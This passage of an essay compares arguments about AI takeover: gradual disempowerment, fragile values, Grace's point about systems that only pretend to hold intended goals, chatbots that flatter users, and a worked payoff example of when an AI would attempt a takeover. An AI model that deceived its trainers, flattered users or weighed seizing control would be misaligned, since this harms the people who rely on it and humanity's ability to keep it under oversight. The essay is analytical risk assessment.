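A government that gets most of its income by taxing wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, because sick or untrained citizens pay less tax. If AI does most of the work and a few technology companies pay most of the tax, the government loses much of that reason. It may also depend less on citizens as soldiers and officials, so citizens have less to withhold if they want to resist. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in ways that make people still less necessary.

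In this argument, the danger comes from dependence. AI doesn't have to match the best humans if it does most jobs well enough at a lower price. An employer might replace an accountant with a system that is slightly worse but costs a tenth as much. No AI has to plan a takeover either, since the process could continue even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) expects that if people build superhuman AI, "we will grant power to it, or it will take it". He also warns that many of the risks would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted. For example, a few giant companies could absorb so much economic and social activity into their AI systems that most people would lose any real influence.

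People may be able to prevent this because they would start with control of the votes, the property and the courts. They could tax AI companies and share the proceeds, or require humans to make decisions in government. Competition makes this harder, since a country that kept people in jobs AI could do more cheaply might fall behind one that replaced them. Whether people would succeed is a political question, and knowing the width of the human range or the score of an optimal agent doesn't help to answer it.

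### What a proven gap would leave open

Even if AI could become far more capable than all of humanity together, arguments for a hostile takeover would still need a reason to expect its goals to conflict with ours. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile because leaving out just one could ruin the result. For example, an AI that valued happiness but lacked boredom might repeat the same perfect moment forever.

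Grace replies that people make this kind of mistake when they write a list from memory, as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. AI systems that learn faces from large numbers of examples rarely leave out the nose. If they learn values in a similar way, their goals may end up close to ours, and people's values also differ. She acknowledges a serious exception, which is that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals, and its real goals could then be almost anything.

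Collier adds that AI's harmful behaviour has so far had familiar causes. Chatbots flatter their users, for example, because flattery keeps them engaged, which makes money for the developer. This is some evidence against the view that AI will have incomprehensible goals. But it comes from systems that could not take over, and Collier agrees that methods that work on a small model may fail on more capable ones.

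An AI's goals also have to reach far enough into the future. Grace points out that a player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to play better. Similarly, an AI that cared only about finishing today's work would have no use for a takeover that took months.

The size of the lead affects which goals are dangerous. Grace observes that control of the universe would help her with almost anything she wants, including romance, but would take so much effort that she never considers it. A large lead might make it easy for an AI. Suppose an AI values cooperation with people at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If a small lead gives it a 30% chance and a huge lead gives it 99%, the same goals are safe with the small lead and dangerous with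 the huge one. But if the AI cared about people keeping control and valued a successful takeover at only 50, it would have no reason to try, however large its lead.

### The arguments side by side

A proof that machines could never be much more capable than the best humans would seriously weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It would barely affect Karnofsky's calculation or the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. It would somewhat weaken Carlsmith's and Amodei's arguments, depending on how small the machines' possible lead turned out to be.

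The table uses the original numbers of the five premises: (1) a narrow human range, (2) an optimum far above it, (3) machines near enough to that optimum, (4) power from intelligence, and (5) catastrophe from conflicting goals. None of the arguments strictly needs the first premise, although a narrow range would give people less time to learn from human-level AI.

| Argument | Lead it assumes | Premises it uses | Objection that would weaken it most |
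|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: people cannot foresee the attack, win or try again | Large enough to defeat humanity as a whole | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Lessons from weaker AI may carry over to the first AI that could win |
| Grace's rapid route through destructive ideas | Small, at finding the idea | 4 and 5, with a small lead in place of a large one | Carrying out the idea may take many people and a lot of equipment |
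| Grace's gradual route through accumulated resources | Small but lasting | 4 and 5, with a small lead in place of a large one | Owners may keep what their AI systems earn |
| Karnofsky: hundreds of millions of copies | None for each copy | 4 and 5, with numbers in place of intelligence | The copies may not share goals or be able to coordinate in secret |
| Carlsmith: power-seeking systems | Above the best humans at some tasks that bring power | Weaker forms of 2 and 3 for those tasks, 4 and 5 | Developers may be able to find and correct bad goals before the systems gain much power |
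| Amodei: a country of geniuses | Modest for each copy, with great speed and numbers | Weaker forms of 2 and 3, 4 and 5 | Experiments, factories and institutions may set the pace |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment | None over the best humans, if AI is cheaper | None | People may use votes, property and law to keep their influence |
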